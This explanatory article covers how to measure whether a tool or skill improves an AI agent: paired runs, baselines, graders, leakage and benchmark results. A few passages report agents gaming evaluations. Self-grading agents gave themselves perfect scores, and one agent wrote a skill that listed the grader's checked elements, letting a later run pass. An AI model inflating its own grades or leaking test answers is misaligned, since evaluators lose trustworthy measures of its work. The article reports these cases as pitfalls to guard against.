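# Measuring whether a tool helps an AI agent: paired runs, objective assertions, blind comparison and LLM judges

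## What is measured when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. Users often give agents something extra, such as a search tool, a page of instructions or a packaged set of procedures. The usual way to test whether the addition improves the work is a small controlled experiment, called an evaluation or "eval". The agent attempts the same tasks with and without the addition, and a grader scores every attempt. The difference between the two average scores, called the lift, estimates the addition's effect, and a mistake in any part of the experiment can distort that estimate.

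### Basic terms

A language model by itself only produces text. The software that turns it into an agent is called a harness, or scaffold. It sends the model the task, supplies tools and files, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps a record. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together.

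A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a web search or a command line. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that the agent can load when a task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. At the start of a run the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full instructions only if the description looks relevant, so a skill can be installed and never read. Skills are convenient to test because folders are easy to add and remove, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillsBench* that the same procedure works for a search system or a memory store.

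A task is one problem with defined inputs and a defined criterion of success. A condition is one of the set-ups being compared, such as "with the skill" or "without the skill" (the baseline). A run is one attempt at one task under one condition. The transcript of a run records everything the agent said and did, while the outcome is the state the run left behind. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader is anything that turns a run into a score, using the transcript, the outcome or both.

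"Better" also needs a definition. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex, sorts the possible goals into outcome (does the app run?), process (did the agent load the skill and follow its steps?), style and efficiency. A skill can do well on one and badly on another. The chip maker NVIDIA, which tests the skills it publishes, reports that in single attempts one skill cut the text the agent processed from about 617,000 tokens (word fragments) to 143,000, while another raised it from 25,000 to 56,000.

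### Why agents are harder to grade than single answers

To test a model on single answers, an evaluator sends a prompt and checks the response. An agent changes files and databases as it works, so an early mistake affects every later step that builds on it. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes all 20 in about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). An evaluator who sees only the final score can tell that a run went wrong, but not at which step.

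There is usually more than one good way to do a long task, and test designers do not foresee them all. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted this solution as a failure, although it was better for the customer than the expected one. Anthropic therefore advises graders to judge what the agent produced and, in most cases, not the steps it took.

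Even a check on the product can be too narrow. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and in a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the grading and the harness changed together, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed, but most of the original shortfall had little to do with the model's ability.

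Identical runs also give different results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents ten times each on 500 real software issues, at two settings of the randomness in the model's choice of words. Across the ten repeats, the share of issues an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the lowest run and the highest. One agent ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Turning off the deliberate randomness did not help, because small numerical differences remain in how the hardware processes requests. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and could then follow different strategies.

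Those figures average over 500 tasks, which hides much of the variation. On a single task, the variation is much larger relative to the differences that people care about. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six pairings of harness and model 52 times. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. After they excluded the few runs that broke the task's data rules, scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Someone who compared two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

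### Why a single pass rate does not show the value of a tool

A pass rate is the share of runs that succeed, and it measures the combination of model, harness and tool together. SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 87 tasks with and without expert-written skills for 18 combinations of model and harness. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass rate of 53.1% with skills, and GPT-5.5 had 51.5% without them. The two scores are almost equal because skills added about 11 points to Claude Opus 4.7's baseline of 42.1%, which was lower than GPT-5.5's.

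Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score is due to the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a larger gap than many advances between models. But most such comparisons use only one run per harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by running the same configuration again. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed, while changing the model altered 26%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) similarly found that the model's effect was about five times as large as the harness's across many benchmarks.

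The harness still matters. Liu and Han found one harness that trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model but led a rival by 14 points with another. To measure a tool's effect, an evaluator has to keep the model and harness fixed and vary only the tool. Testing only the version with the tool is not enough, as an OpenHands tutorial explains, because the model might have passed without it.

The lift measured this way still depends on the test setup. Across the 18 combinations in SkillsBench, average lift ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to nine combinations and found that on 37% of the tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. In some failures, the agent struggled to carry out the procedure the skill recommended. A claim such as "this skill adds 15 points"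 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the harness and the tasks.

### Three kinds of grader

A program is the cheapest grader and the most consistent, because it returns the same verdict whenever it is given the same file. It can compare a number, run a test suite or look up a reservation. Its weakness is that it rejects correct work in a form that the program's author did not expect. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found an example in SkillsBench. One task asks for Excel formulas, but its grader reads only the results stored in the file beside the formulas, and some software saves formulas without results. Zhang and Long gave the grader two versions of one workbook with the same formulas in all 143 formula cells. The version with stored results passed all six tests and the other passed three, although Excel would have calculated the missing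 values on opening it. The skill for this task includes an instruction to recalculate before saving, so some of its lift, from 9% to 80%, may reflect a requirement that the task description left out.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare the work of an agent. It can assess free text and qualities that are hard to check with code. In Kundel and Chua's example, a program checks that the agent ran the installation command and created the right file, and a model then reads the finished project to see whether it follows the requested conventions. However, a judge may give different verdicts on the same work, it costs more than a script, and its accuracy is unknown until someone compares it with human graders.

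The judge should also not be the agent that did the work. BuidlGuidl's *Evaluating agent skills* reports that when a team let agents grade themselves to save time, all 24 runs received perfect scores, including those without a skill. In an earlier round with independent grading, one no-skill baseline scored 0 out of 10.

Evaluators check the other graders against the judgments of human experts in the subject. Experts also notice faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a report that gets every detail right but misses the point of the request. They are slow and expensive, and they can disagree about open-ended work. Anthropic recommends grading with programs wherever possible, with models where the task needs them, and with people mainly to validate the other graders.

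### A workflow that combines the parts

In early 2026 Anthropic added testing to skill-creator, a skill whose instructions lead an agent through writing and improving other skills. Anthropic's *Skill Creator* page names four agents that divide the work: an executor, a grader, a comparator and an analyzer. The instruction files, which Public Agent Wiki's *skill-creator skill (anthropics/skills)* reproduces, set out the procedure:

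1. The user and the agent agree on two or three realistic prompts, and add more once the skill has taken shape.
2. For each prompt, two executors start at the same time, one with the skill and one without. If the aim is to improve an existing skill, the old version serves as the baseline. Each executor begins with a clean context, so that nothing carries over from another run.
3. The grader marks every assertion about the output, a statement that is either true or false, as passed or failed and cites its evidence. Where code can do the check, the instructions call for a script.
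4. Another script averages pass rate, time and tokens for each condition and calculates the differences.
5. The analyzer looks for patterns that averages conceal, such as an assertion that passes in both conditions or a task whose result changes from run to run.
6. A person reads the outputs and comments on them, the agent revises the skill, and the cycle starts again.

The comparator is optional. It receives two outputs labeled A and B, with no indication of which condition produced each, and uses a rubric (a written list of criteria) to pick the better one. According to the instructions, most users are unlikely to need it.

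In *Anthropic brings evals to skill-creator. Here's why that's a big deal*, Fernandez (2026) tried the workflow on a skill for reviewing JavaScript code. The agent scored 100% both with and without the skill. The test files contained well-known mistakes that Claude Opus 4.6 catches without help, so the experiment could not show a benefit, and the skill might still be useful on harder code.

What counts as a good result depends on the skill's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* separates "capability uplift" skills, which let the model do something it cannot do reliably or at all, from "encoded preference" skills, which arrange steps it can already perform in the order a particular team wants. A capability skill might place text correctly on a PDF form without fillable fields, while a preference skill might review a confidentiality agreement against a company's own criteria. A capability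 skill can become unnecessary as models improve, so its owner repeats the test to learn when the model passes without it. A preference skill lasts longer, and its owner tests whether the agent follows the team's process. A large lift is less informative for a preference skill, because an agent without the skill cannot know the company's criteria and will fail any assertion about them.

### An example with 20 tasks

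Suppose a finance team uses an agent to edit spreadsheets and has written a skill for it. The team collects 20 tasks from past work, each consisting of a workbook and a request. It keeps the model, the harness and the prompts the same, and runs each task once without the skill and once with it, for 40 runs in all. A program opens each finished workbook and checks assertions such as "the total in cell B12 is 4,310". A task passes if all its assertions hold.

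The numbers are invented, but evaluations of this size are common. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, and Kundel and Chua suggest 10 to 20 prompts. NVIDIA ran 85% of its published skill evaluations with a single attempt per task.

The agent passes 10 of the 20 tasks without the skill and 15 with it. The lift is 15/20 − 10/20 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points, and the team has to decide from this result whether to install the skill for everyone.

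## Running the same tasks with and without the tool

The finance team's 25-point difference estimates the effect of its skill only if the 40 runs differed in nothing else that matters. The standard way to arrange this is the paired protocol, which uses the same tasks in both conditions so that a hard task does not put either condition at a disadvantage.

### The protocol step by step

1. Write the tasks. Each needs a prompt, input files and a grader. For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues also require a reference solution that passes the grader, which shows that the task is solvable. The checkers in *ClawShiftBench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks that depend on skills, must reject a prepared wrong answer as well.
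2. Build a fresh environment for every run. This is usually a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with fixed software versions, which the harness deletes afterwards.
3. Hold everything else fixed: the model and its settings, the prompt, the files, the other tools, the limits on time and tokens, and the grader.
4. Change only access to the tool. For a skill, the evaluator puts the folder in one container and leaves it out of the other. SkillsBench prompts never name the skill, because an agent in ordinary use has to notice for itself that one applies.
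5. Score both conditions with the same grader. Evaluators who find a bug in it have to regrade both conditions with the corrected version, as the team behind *Skill-Venus* (2026), a study of how agents search for skills, did.
6. Subtract. If sᵢ is the average score on task i over any repeated runs, the lift over N tasks is (1/N) Σ (sᵢ with the tool − sᵢ without it). Every task counts equally, however often the agent attempted it.

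Many harnesses save notes between sessions, and a baseline run that can read notes from a run with the skill no longer measures performance without it. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design that has no results yet, therefore bases its headline comparison on runs with memory switched off. Each of these runs starts in a new session and working directory, shares no history or cache with the others, and adds nothing to the context of later runs. A separate set of runs keeps memory on to measure memory's effect. In both sets, the container can reach only the model and the online services that a task declares, because an agent with open internet access might look up a published answer.

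Both conditions should also run in the same period. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), many of the no-skill runs came from earlier work. The settings were identical, but the provider may have changed the hosted model in the meantime, and the measured lift from the skills would then include any effect of that change.

Some tasks should test whether the agent avoids using the tool when it isn't needed. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills), an NVIDIA framework that can generate four kinds of prompt for each skill. One names the skill, one describes a situation that calls for it, one buries the same need in realistic background detail, and one is a negative control, a request that the skill should not handle. For a skill about the version-control program git, a negative control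 might be "what is the capital of France?" A near miss, such as a question about what the git skill does, is more demanding because it relates to the skill but can be answered without carrying out the procedure. The expected lift on a negative control is zero, so including these tasks in the overall average would lower it without showing whether the skill had interfered. It therefore makes sense to report them separately.

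### What the baseline contains

The right baseline depends on the decision. A team considering a new skill compares it with no skill. A team that has revised a skill compares the new version with the old one, since the new version can be much better than no skill and still be worse than the old one. If the agent will work among dozens of other skills, the baseline should contain those skills too.

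Kevin and colleagues recommend the last option, keeping a fixed set of other skills in both conditions and adding or withholding only the one under test. Some of the other skills may be prerequisites, while others are decoys, plausible alternatives that the agent should pass over. They argue that an empty workspace inflates the lift, because the lift then includes the benefit of having any skill to find as well as the benefit of the skill's content. This matters most when the agent earns points for finding and opening skills. When only the finished work is scored, the practical reason for decoys is that the agent will have to choose among skills once the skill is installed.

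ACES separates these two demands on a skill by running it in two modes. In isolation mode the workspace holds only the target skill, while in group mode it also holds the decoys. The "routing premium" is the lift in group mode minus the lift in isolation mode. Suppose the finance team's skill added 25 points in isolation and 15 in a group. The premium would be −10 points, and the team should check the skill's name and description, which the agent uses to choose a skill, before rewriting the instructions.

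A crowded workspace has other drawbacks. Kevin and colleagues tested five skills with 1 to 50 skills visible to the agent. With up to 20 visible, the average lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average run lengthened from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 visible, the pass rate with the skill was 55%, compared with 72.5% when it was the only one, and a run took 1,290 seconds.

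A "no-skill" baseline can also include skills built into the harness. Zhang and Long report on the opening instructions of 190 SkillsBench runs in the OpenHands harness. The 48 skills that come with OpenHands appeared in the instructions for 155 of the 184 runs with skills and four of the six "no-skill" runs. The difference between conditions can still show what the task's own skill added if the built-in skills appear equally often in both. However, a lift measured in OpenHands is not strictly comparable with one measured in a harness with different built-in skills.

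### Crashed runs and timeouts

Some runs end without a result, and the evaluator needs to decide how to treat them before seeing any scores. The usual rule separates agent failures from system failures. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* counts a run as an ordinary attempt if it reaches its limit or ends in an agent error, and rejects it if a system error interrupted it. Dong and colleagues repeat runs that fail because of a network fault or a crashed server. If these failures persist under one condition, they report the comparison as unavailable.

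A run that times out should normally count as a failure, because a skill can make an agent slower. If evaluators discard these runs, they compare only the attempts that finished and may miss the harm. Li and colleagues replace a timed-out run with a completed one when one is available, and otherwise score it as a failure.

Whether timeouts are counted as failures or dropped can matter more for individual tasks than for the average. Zhang and Long reanalyzed 8,769 public SkillsBench runs, of which 1,013 had timed out without a score. In the batch that contained these timeouts, the baseline was 26.4% when they were counted as failures and 31.7% when they were dropped. The choice changed the lift by more than 5 points on 20 tasks, and by more than 10 points on seven of those. It didn't change the main conclusions, partly because timeouts were about equally common with skills (23.6%) and without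 them (24.1%).

### When the skill contains the answers

If the finance team's skill included the expected value of cell B12, 4,310, the agent would pass the test but do no better on next month's workbook. This leakage is worse for a paired comparison than contamination, in which the test was in the model's training data. Contamination can raise the scores both with and without the skill, but leakage raises only the score with it, so the whole increase is counted as lift.

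To screen for leakage, SkillsBench requires each skill to help with a class of problems and to be written independently of the benchmark, from public material or the author's earlier professional experience. A skill may not contain task-specific file names, constants or identifiers, commands that solve the task outright, references to particular tests, or expected outputs. An AI agent checks each submission against these rules, and then a human maintainer reviews it.

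A skill is more likely to contain test answers when someone revises it after seeing the test results. *SkillRevise* (2026) presents a method that improves skills using records of earlier attempts, and its developers checked a sample of the revised skills by hand for answers and facts about hidden tests. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated part of this check with a program that lists every distinctive identifier and decimal number that appears in the hidden tests or reference solution but not in the material the reviser can see. The program rejects a revision that introduces one such number or two such identifiers.

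These screens miss general instructions that happen to match a hidden rule in the grader. One SkillsBench task asks how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. An agent can find the required map projection in the skill but not in the prompt. Zhang and Long submitted three answers for the same earthquake, each calculated with a different method: 3,553 km, 4,153 km and 3,878 km. Only the last, which used the skill's projection, passed. They identified three tasks with gaps like this, including the spreadsheet task whose grader reads only stored results. These tasks made up 4% of the comparisons but 17% of the total lift, and removing them lowered the average lift in Zhang and Long's data from 17.6 to 15.3 points. This 2.3-point drop is an upper limit on the distortion, because the skills for these tasks also give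 legitimate help.

*ClawShiftBench* deliberately hides the rule from agents without the skill. In one task, the agent has to choose which of three product changes belong in a release note. The skill includes a rule to leave out changes that only appear on restricted debugging screens, and an agent without the skill will plausibly include one. This is a fair test of whether the agent applies a company's rules, if the skill is meant to convey them. The lift then measures access to the rule, and it would be misleading to present it as better reasoning or writing.

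### Results from SkillsBench

Li and colleagues drew their 87 tasks from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. The tasks cover eight fields, and the contributors estimated that 81 of them would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each of 18 configurations (pairings of a model and a harness) ran every task three times under each of two conditions, for a total of 9,396 runs, and programs did all the grading.

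The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a lift of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average lift was 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, where the models may already have known most of what the skills contained. The average pass rate fell on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to skills that prescribe a complex procedure when a simple one would be enough. For example, the skill for an exam-scheduling task recommends a formulation that would need about 245,000 yes-or-no variables, while the reference solution uses a lighter search method. However, the largest average loss was only 7.4 points, and when Zhang and Long reanalyzed overlapping data, they found gains clearly beyond chance on 30 tasks and such losses on none.

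The 16.6-point lift was measured using good skills on tasks that suit them, and both choices favor a high lift. Reviewers tried each candidate task with and without its skill and rejected tasks where the skill made no measurable difference. They also took skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point scale, while publicly available skills averaged 6.2.

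An agent can do worse with skills it writes for itself. In a further test on three configurations, one session of the agent wrote skills for the task using Anthropic's skill-creator, and a second session attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates fell below the no-skill baseline by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. In one case, the generated skill wrongly stated that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent submitted a mass off by a factor of about a thousand. In another, the first session wrote its skill inside the test environment and listed the exact page elements the grader would check, and this leak let the second session pass.

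The reasons for the overall drop are less clear. In 10 of 12 audited transcripts from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills. Unread skills can hardly have lowered the score by 11 points, so some of the drop probably has another source, such as missing runs. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one environment, and the agent sometimes used up the attempt writing the skill before it started the task. This way of generating skills did badly, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent's own skills are useless when it can test and revise them.

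### Normalized gain

A configuration that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 30% can gain 70. Normalized gain adjusts for this by dividing the lift by the room for improvement:

g = (pass rate with the tool − pass rate without it) / (1 − pass rate without it)

For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, g = (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.158 / 0.485 = 0.326, so the skills closed about 33% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a larger lift, 23.2 points, but started from 26.9% and closed slightly less of its gap. The table shows some of Li and colleagues' results, all from the OpenHands harness except the last row.

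| Model | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Lift (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
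| Average of all 18 configurations | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

The average normalized gain is 25.5%. The average pass rates would give 16.6 / 66.1 = 25.1%, but Li and colleagues calculated g for each configuration and then averaged the results. The measure becomes unstable when the pass rate without the tool is close to 100%. An agent that falls from 95% to 90% with the tool loses 5 points, but its normalized gain is −100%. Evaluators should therefore report normalized gain alongside both pass rates.

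### Results from ACES

SkillsBench has a shared set of tasks, whereas ACES tests each skill on tasks made for that skill. Kevin and colleagues report 947 paired cases, run in four harnesses, from 58 skills in use at companies or published for general use. Each run's composite score was the average of six scores between 0 and 1. The composite rose from 0.5326 without the skill to 0.7460 with it, a lift of 0.2134. It increased in 689 cases, stayed the same in 171 and fell in 87.

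Whether 0.2134 is a fair measure of improvement depends on what the six scores reward.

| Score | What it checks | Lift | Can an agent without the skill earn full marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill execution | The agent opened the expected skill, ran its script, read before acting and recovered from errors | 0.326 | Apparently not, if the task calls for the skill |
| Behavior check | The run met a list of expectations written for the task | 0.298 | Not if the list includes reading the skill |
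| Skill efficiency | The agent opened only relevant skills and wasted few tool calls | 0.276 | Probably not |
| Goal accuracy | The conversation achieved the stated goal | 0.217 | Yes |
| Accuracy | An LLM judge answered five yes-or-no questions about the final response | 0.143 | Doubtful |
| Security | The run avoided unsafe operations and leaks of secrets | about 0.02 | Yes |

The first three scores in the table supply 70% of the composite lift, but at least part of their contribution shows only that agents use a skill when they have one, because an agent cannot open a file that the evaluator has removed. This helps when debugging a skill, but it is not evidence of better work. Kevin and colleagues recognize the problem and also report an outcome-only lift of 0.1799, which averages accuracy and goal accuracy.

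Even this figure may be too high, because one of the five questions behind the accuracy score is whether the agent identified the correct skill. An agent that produces a perfect answer without the skill could get 0.8, while the same answer with the skill would get 1.0. The entire lift in accuracy is 0.143, so this question could account for all of it. The actual effect depends on how strictly the judge applied the question to runs that had no skill to identify. Goal accuracy, which has no such question, rose from 0.472 to 0.689 and is the best evidence in the study that the skills improved results.

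Goal accuracy may also be biased, because it compares the run with a reference answer. ACES lets a team refine its test cases from recorded runs by replacing the reference with an agent's final answer and adding the observed steps to the list of expected behavior. If the agent had access to the skill in those runs, the tests will favor agents that work the way the skill recommends. A team can avoid this by writing its reference answers before any runs and not changing them afterward.

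Missing runs made a smaller difference. In a later check of the data, 40 cases had a score without the skill but none with it. When Kevin and colleagues counted all of these against the skill, the composite lift fell from 0.215 to 0.184.

NVIDIA has since published results for more than 300 of its own skills, tested in Claude Code and Codex. In the August 12, 2026 snapshot, the average lift across five dimensions was 31 points out of 100. The company acknowledges that an agent without the skill cannot earn some of the points for "discoverability" and "efficiency". It says the 41-point gain in "correctness" was measured consistently in both conditions, but in ACES this dimension is the accuracy score. If the public version uses the same five questions, the doubt about the correct skill applies there too.

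The 87 cases with a negative lift had different causes. Sometimes the run with the skill broke down. In other cases the agent read the skill and then gave a truncated answer, skipped a check or made extra tool calls without improving the result. Scores for the final answer can also miss harm. In a separate single trial of a skill for removing secrets from transcripts, the runs with and without the skill both received full marks for accuracy and goal accuracy, but a program that searched the intermediate files found a planted fake password only in the run with the skill.

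Rating a skill's document was a poor substitute for running the skill. Kevin and colleagues scored skill documents in two ways, with about 50 automatic rules and with an LLM judge that rated qualities such as clarity. They compared both scores with the composite lift of 62 skills. The rank correlations were −0.02 and −0.03, where 1 would mean that better-rated skills always had a higher lift and 0 would mean no tendency either way. With only 62 skills, a weak correlation of up to about 0.23 remains possible, but neither score is reliable enough to predict which skills help. Document checks are still useful for other purposes, such as finding exposed passwords or missing instructions.

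### A study with much smaller gains

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a less favorable result from seven models on 607 tasks: the 87 from SkillsBench, 186 on editing office documents from the DocOps benchmark, and 334 on software tools from a collection by the company Tessl. With the three sources weighted equally, human-written skills gave every model only a small average gain.

The same study reports very large effects on only 103 of its tasks, where skills raised the score of GPT-5.6-luna by 31.1 points and lowered that of the small model Gemma-4-E4B by 8.8. To study why weaker models fail to benefit, Yang and colleagues kept only tasks on which the skill helped stronger models by at least 10 points and helped them at least 10 points more than the weak ones. Strong models were therefore almost certain to gain on these tasks. Each model also attempted each task only once per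 condition, so the selection favored tasks on which a strong model had been lucky with the skill or unlucky without it.

Zhang and Long show how large such a selection effect can be. They held back one run per condition and used other runs to pick out the SkillsBench comparisons in which a skill seemed to do harm. The average loss in those comparisons was 55.6 points in the runs used for the selection and 6.9 points in the runs held back. The small average over all 607 tasks is more relevant than the 31 points to a team deciding whether to install a skill.

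Several differences could explain why that average is so far below the 16.6 points in SkillsBench, most obviously the choice of tasks. SkillsBench rejected tasks on which skills made no difference, and it has only a third of the weight in the larger study. DocOps gives each task a general reference for its type of document. The one for spreadsheets is about 11,500 characters long and doesn't mention the specific task. Tessl's tasks use skills from the tools' makers, and an LLM judge scores them against a rubric.

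The models differ too. Yang and colleagues included small models that often did not follow the skill. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on the 103 selected tasks, the agent had violated a requirement stated in the skill. But the strongest models also gained little on average across all tasks, so weak models cannot be the whole explanation.

The way the agent received the skill probably does not account for the gap. Yang and colleagues put the skill directly into the model's context, while in SkillsBench the agent has to find and open it. Direct delivery removes the risk that the agent overlooks the skill, so it should, if anything, increase the lift, although a long document can distract a weak model. A single run per condition makes the results for individual tasks noisy but does not bias the average over 607 tasks. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so the role of the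 tasks remains an inference. It is plausible, though, and implies that a team installing a general-purpose skill should not expect the SkillsBench figure.

### Why lift can shrink as models improve

A skill can turn a failure into a success only on a task that the agent would otherwise fail. Let p be the pass rate without the skill, r the share of those failures that the skill repairs, and h the share of the successes that it spoils. Then

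lift = (1 − p) × r − p × h

Suppose a skill fixes 40% of the tasks a model would fail without it, but causes failures on 5% of the tasks the model would otherwise pass. For a model that passes 30% of tasks unaided, the lift is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.265, or 26.5 points. The lift is 13 points for a model that passes 60% unaided, and −0.5 points for one that passes 90%. It falls even though the skill is the same and each stronger model still passes more tasks overall.

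Kevin and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed the model but kept the Codex harness. With GPT-5.5, the baseline rose sharply and the lift shrank, while the score with the skill stayed high. In SkillsBench, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 in OpenHands raised the baseline from 42.1% to 45.7% and reduced the lift from 11.1 to 8.4 points. Less room for improvement explains only part of that drop, because the normalized gain also fell, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

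A better model sometimes gains more. GPT-5.5 had a higher baseline than GPT-5.4 Mini and also a larger lift, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had both the lowest baseline and the smallest lift in the benchmark. Stronger models can follow instructions that weaker ones cannot, so r may rise along with p. In that case, lift is often largest for a model that can follow the skill but does not already have the information in it.

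When the lift falls, a team may want to switch the skill off for tasks the agent already handles well. Zhang and Long tested a rule that skips the skill whenever the baseline pass rate is at least 80%. On the recorded SkillsBench runs, the rule appeared to add 2.65 points over always loading the skill, but it added 0.02 points on runs that weren't used to decide when to skip it.

The false gain arises because the same lucky baseline runs both trigger the rule and supply the score. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill, it passes all three baseline runs about 34% of the time (0.7³). The rule then skips the skill and records a score of 100%, although the true rate is 70%. On average, this adds about 10 points for a skill that has no effect. A team that wants to retire a skill should decide with one set of runs and check the decision with new ones.

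## What the difference between the two conditions estimates

A team that reports that a skill "helped" may mean that the agent does better with the skill installed, that a new version beats the old one, that opening the skill improves a run, or that the skill is a better use of tokens than letting the agent work longer. Each claim needs its own comparison, and one can be true of a skill while another is false. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, examined the designs of 35 studies of tools, skills and memory for agents, and argues that some results that seem to conflict are answers to different questions. Zhang chose the studies to illustrate these differences, so we can't tell from the review how common any mistake is, but its arithmetic doesn't depend on which studies it includes.

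### The effect of making a tool available

A task's expected success under a condition is the share of runs that would pass if the evaluator could repeat them indefinitely. Let μ₁(x) be the expected success on task x with the tool available, and μ₀(x) the expected success without it. The total effect of making the tool available is the average difference over the tasks of interest:

total effect = average over all tasks x of [μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)]

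The lift from a paired evaluation estimates this quantity. For the finance team, the estimate is 25 points, based on one run per task in each condition.

The total effect includes everything that follows from installing the skill. An agent may change its approach after seeing only the skill's description, open the skill and ignore it, or spend more time and tokens because of it. These effects will also occur after installation, so they belong in the estimate if the team is deciding whether to install the skill. But the total effect doesn't explain why a skill helped or failed.

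Sometimes a skill fails because the agent never reads it. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports a test of skills revised by automatic optimizers. On τ³-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, the agent had to decide for itself whether to open each skill. It opened the version from SkillOpt, which kept the original description, in none of 75 attempts, and the version from GEPA, which rewrote the description, in 60 of 75. A lift near zero for the SkillOpt version would therefore be almost no evidence of the quality of its instructions.

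*OpenSkillEval* (2026) also found that agents do not reliably use a skill just because it is in their workspace, and added a condition in which the agent must use it. Forced use is a better test of the skill's instructions, but results from agents that are free to ignore the skill are closer to what users will experience. In either case, the evaluator should report how often the agent opened the skill.

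### The effect of swapping one version for another

Comparing a new version of a skill with the old one estimates the effect of switching versions, which is usually smaller than the effect of having the skill at all. In *SkillJuror* (2026), the pass rate on 82 tasks was 29.0% without skills, 42.0% with the original skills and 46.1% after the researchers reorganized them so that the agent could read details as needed. The original skills added 13.0 points, and the reorganization added another 4.1.

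Without the no-skill condition, a harmful tool can look helpful because it does better than the tool it replaced. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its tasks with no search tool, 35% with an old one and 42% with a new one. The swap raises the pass rate by 7 percentage points, but the agent would do better without either tool. Zhang notes that when papers on retrieval, the step that selects which tools or skills an agent sees, measure success on whole tasks, most report only the gain from a swap.

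Scoring a component alone is not a reliable substitute for full runs, because a component can score well and still make the agent worse. Zhang describes a program that predicted agents' failures on recorded data with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the program was allowed to intervene, one model's success rate fell by 26 points. Inserting a new component's output into old transcripts is no more reliable, because the agent would have acted differently from that point on. In one experiment, switching models partway through a run changed 61 to 94% of the later actions.

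### Looking only at runs in which the agent opened the tool

If an agent opens a skill on only some tasks, comparing those tasks with the rest is an unreliable way to measure the skill's effect, because the agent chose the groups. If it opens the skill only on hard tasks, the skill will appear to do harm. An evaluator might make this comparison because the tasks on which the agent did not open the skill seem to dilute its effect.

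In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) tested 17 models on short programming and mathematics problems, running every problem with and without a tool that searched a library of eight or nine skills. Each search returned the full text of the three best matches. For the problems on which a search had returned a skill, they subtracted the success rate without the tool from the success rate with it. This difference is a trigger-conditioned lift, because it counts only the tasks on which the agent triggered the tool.

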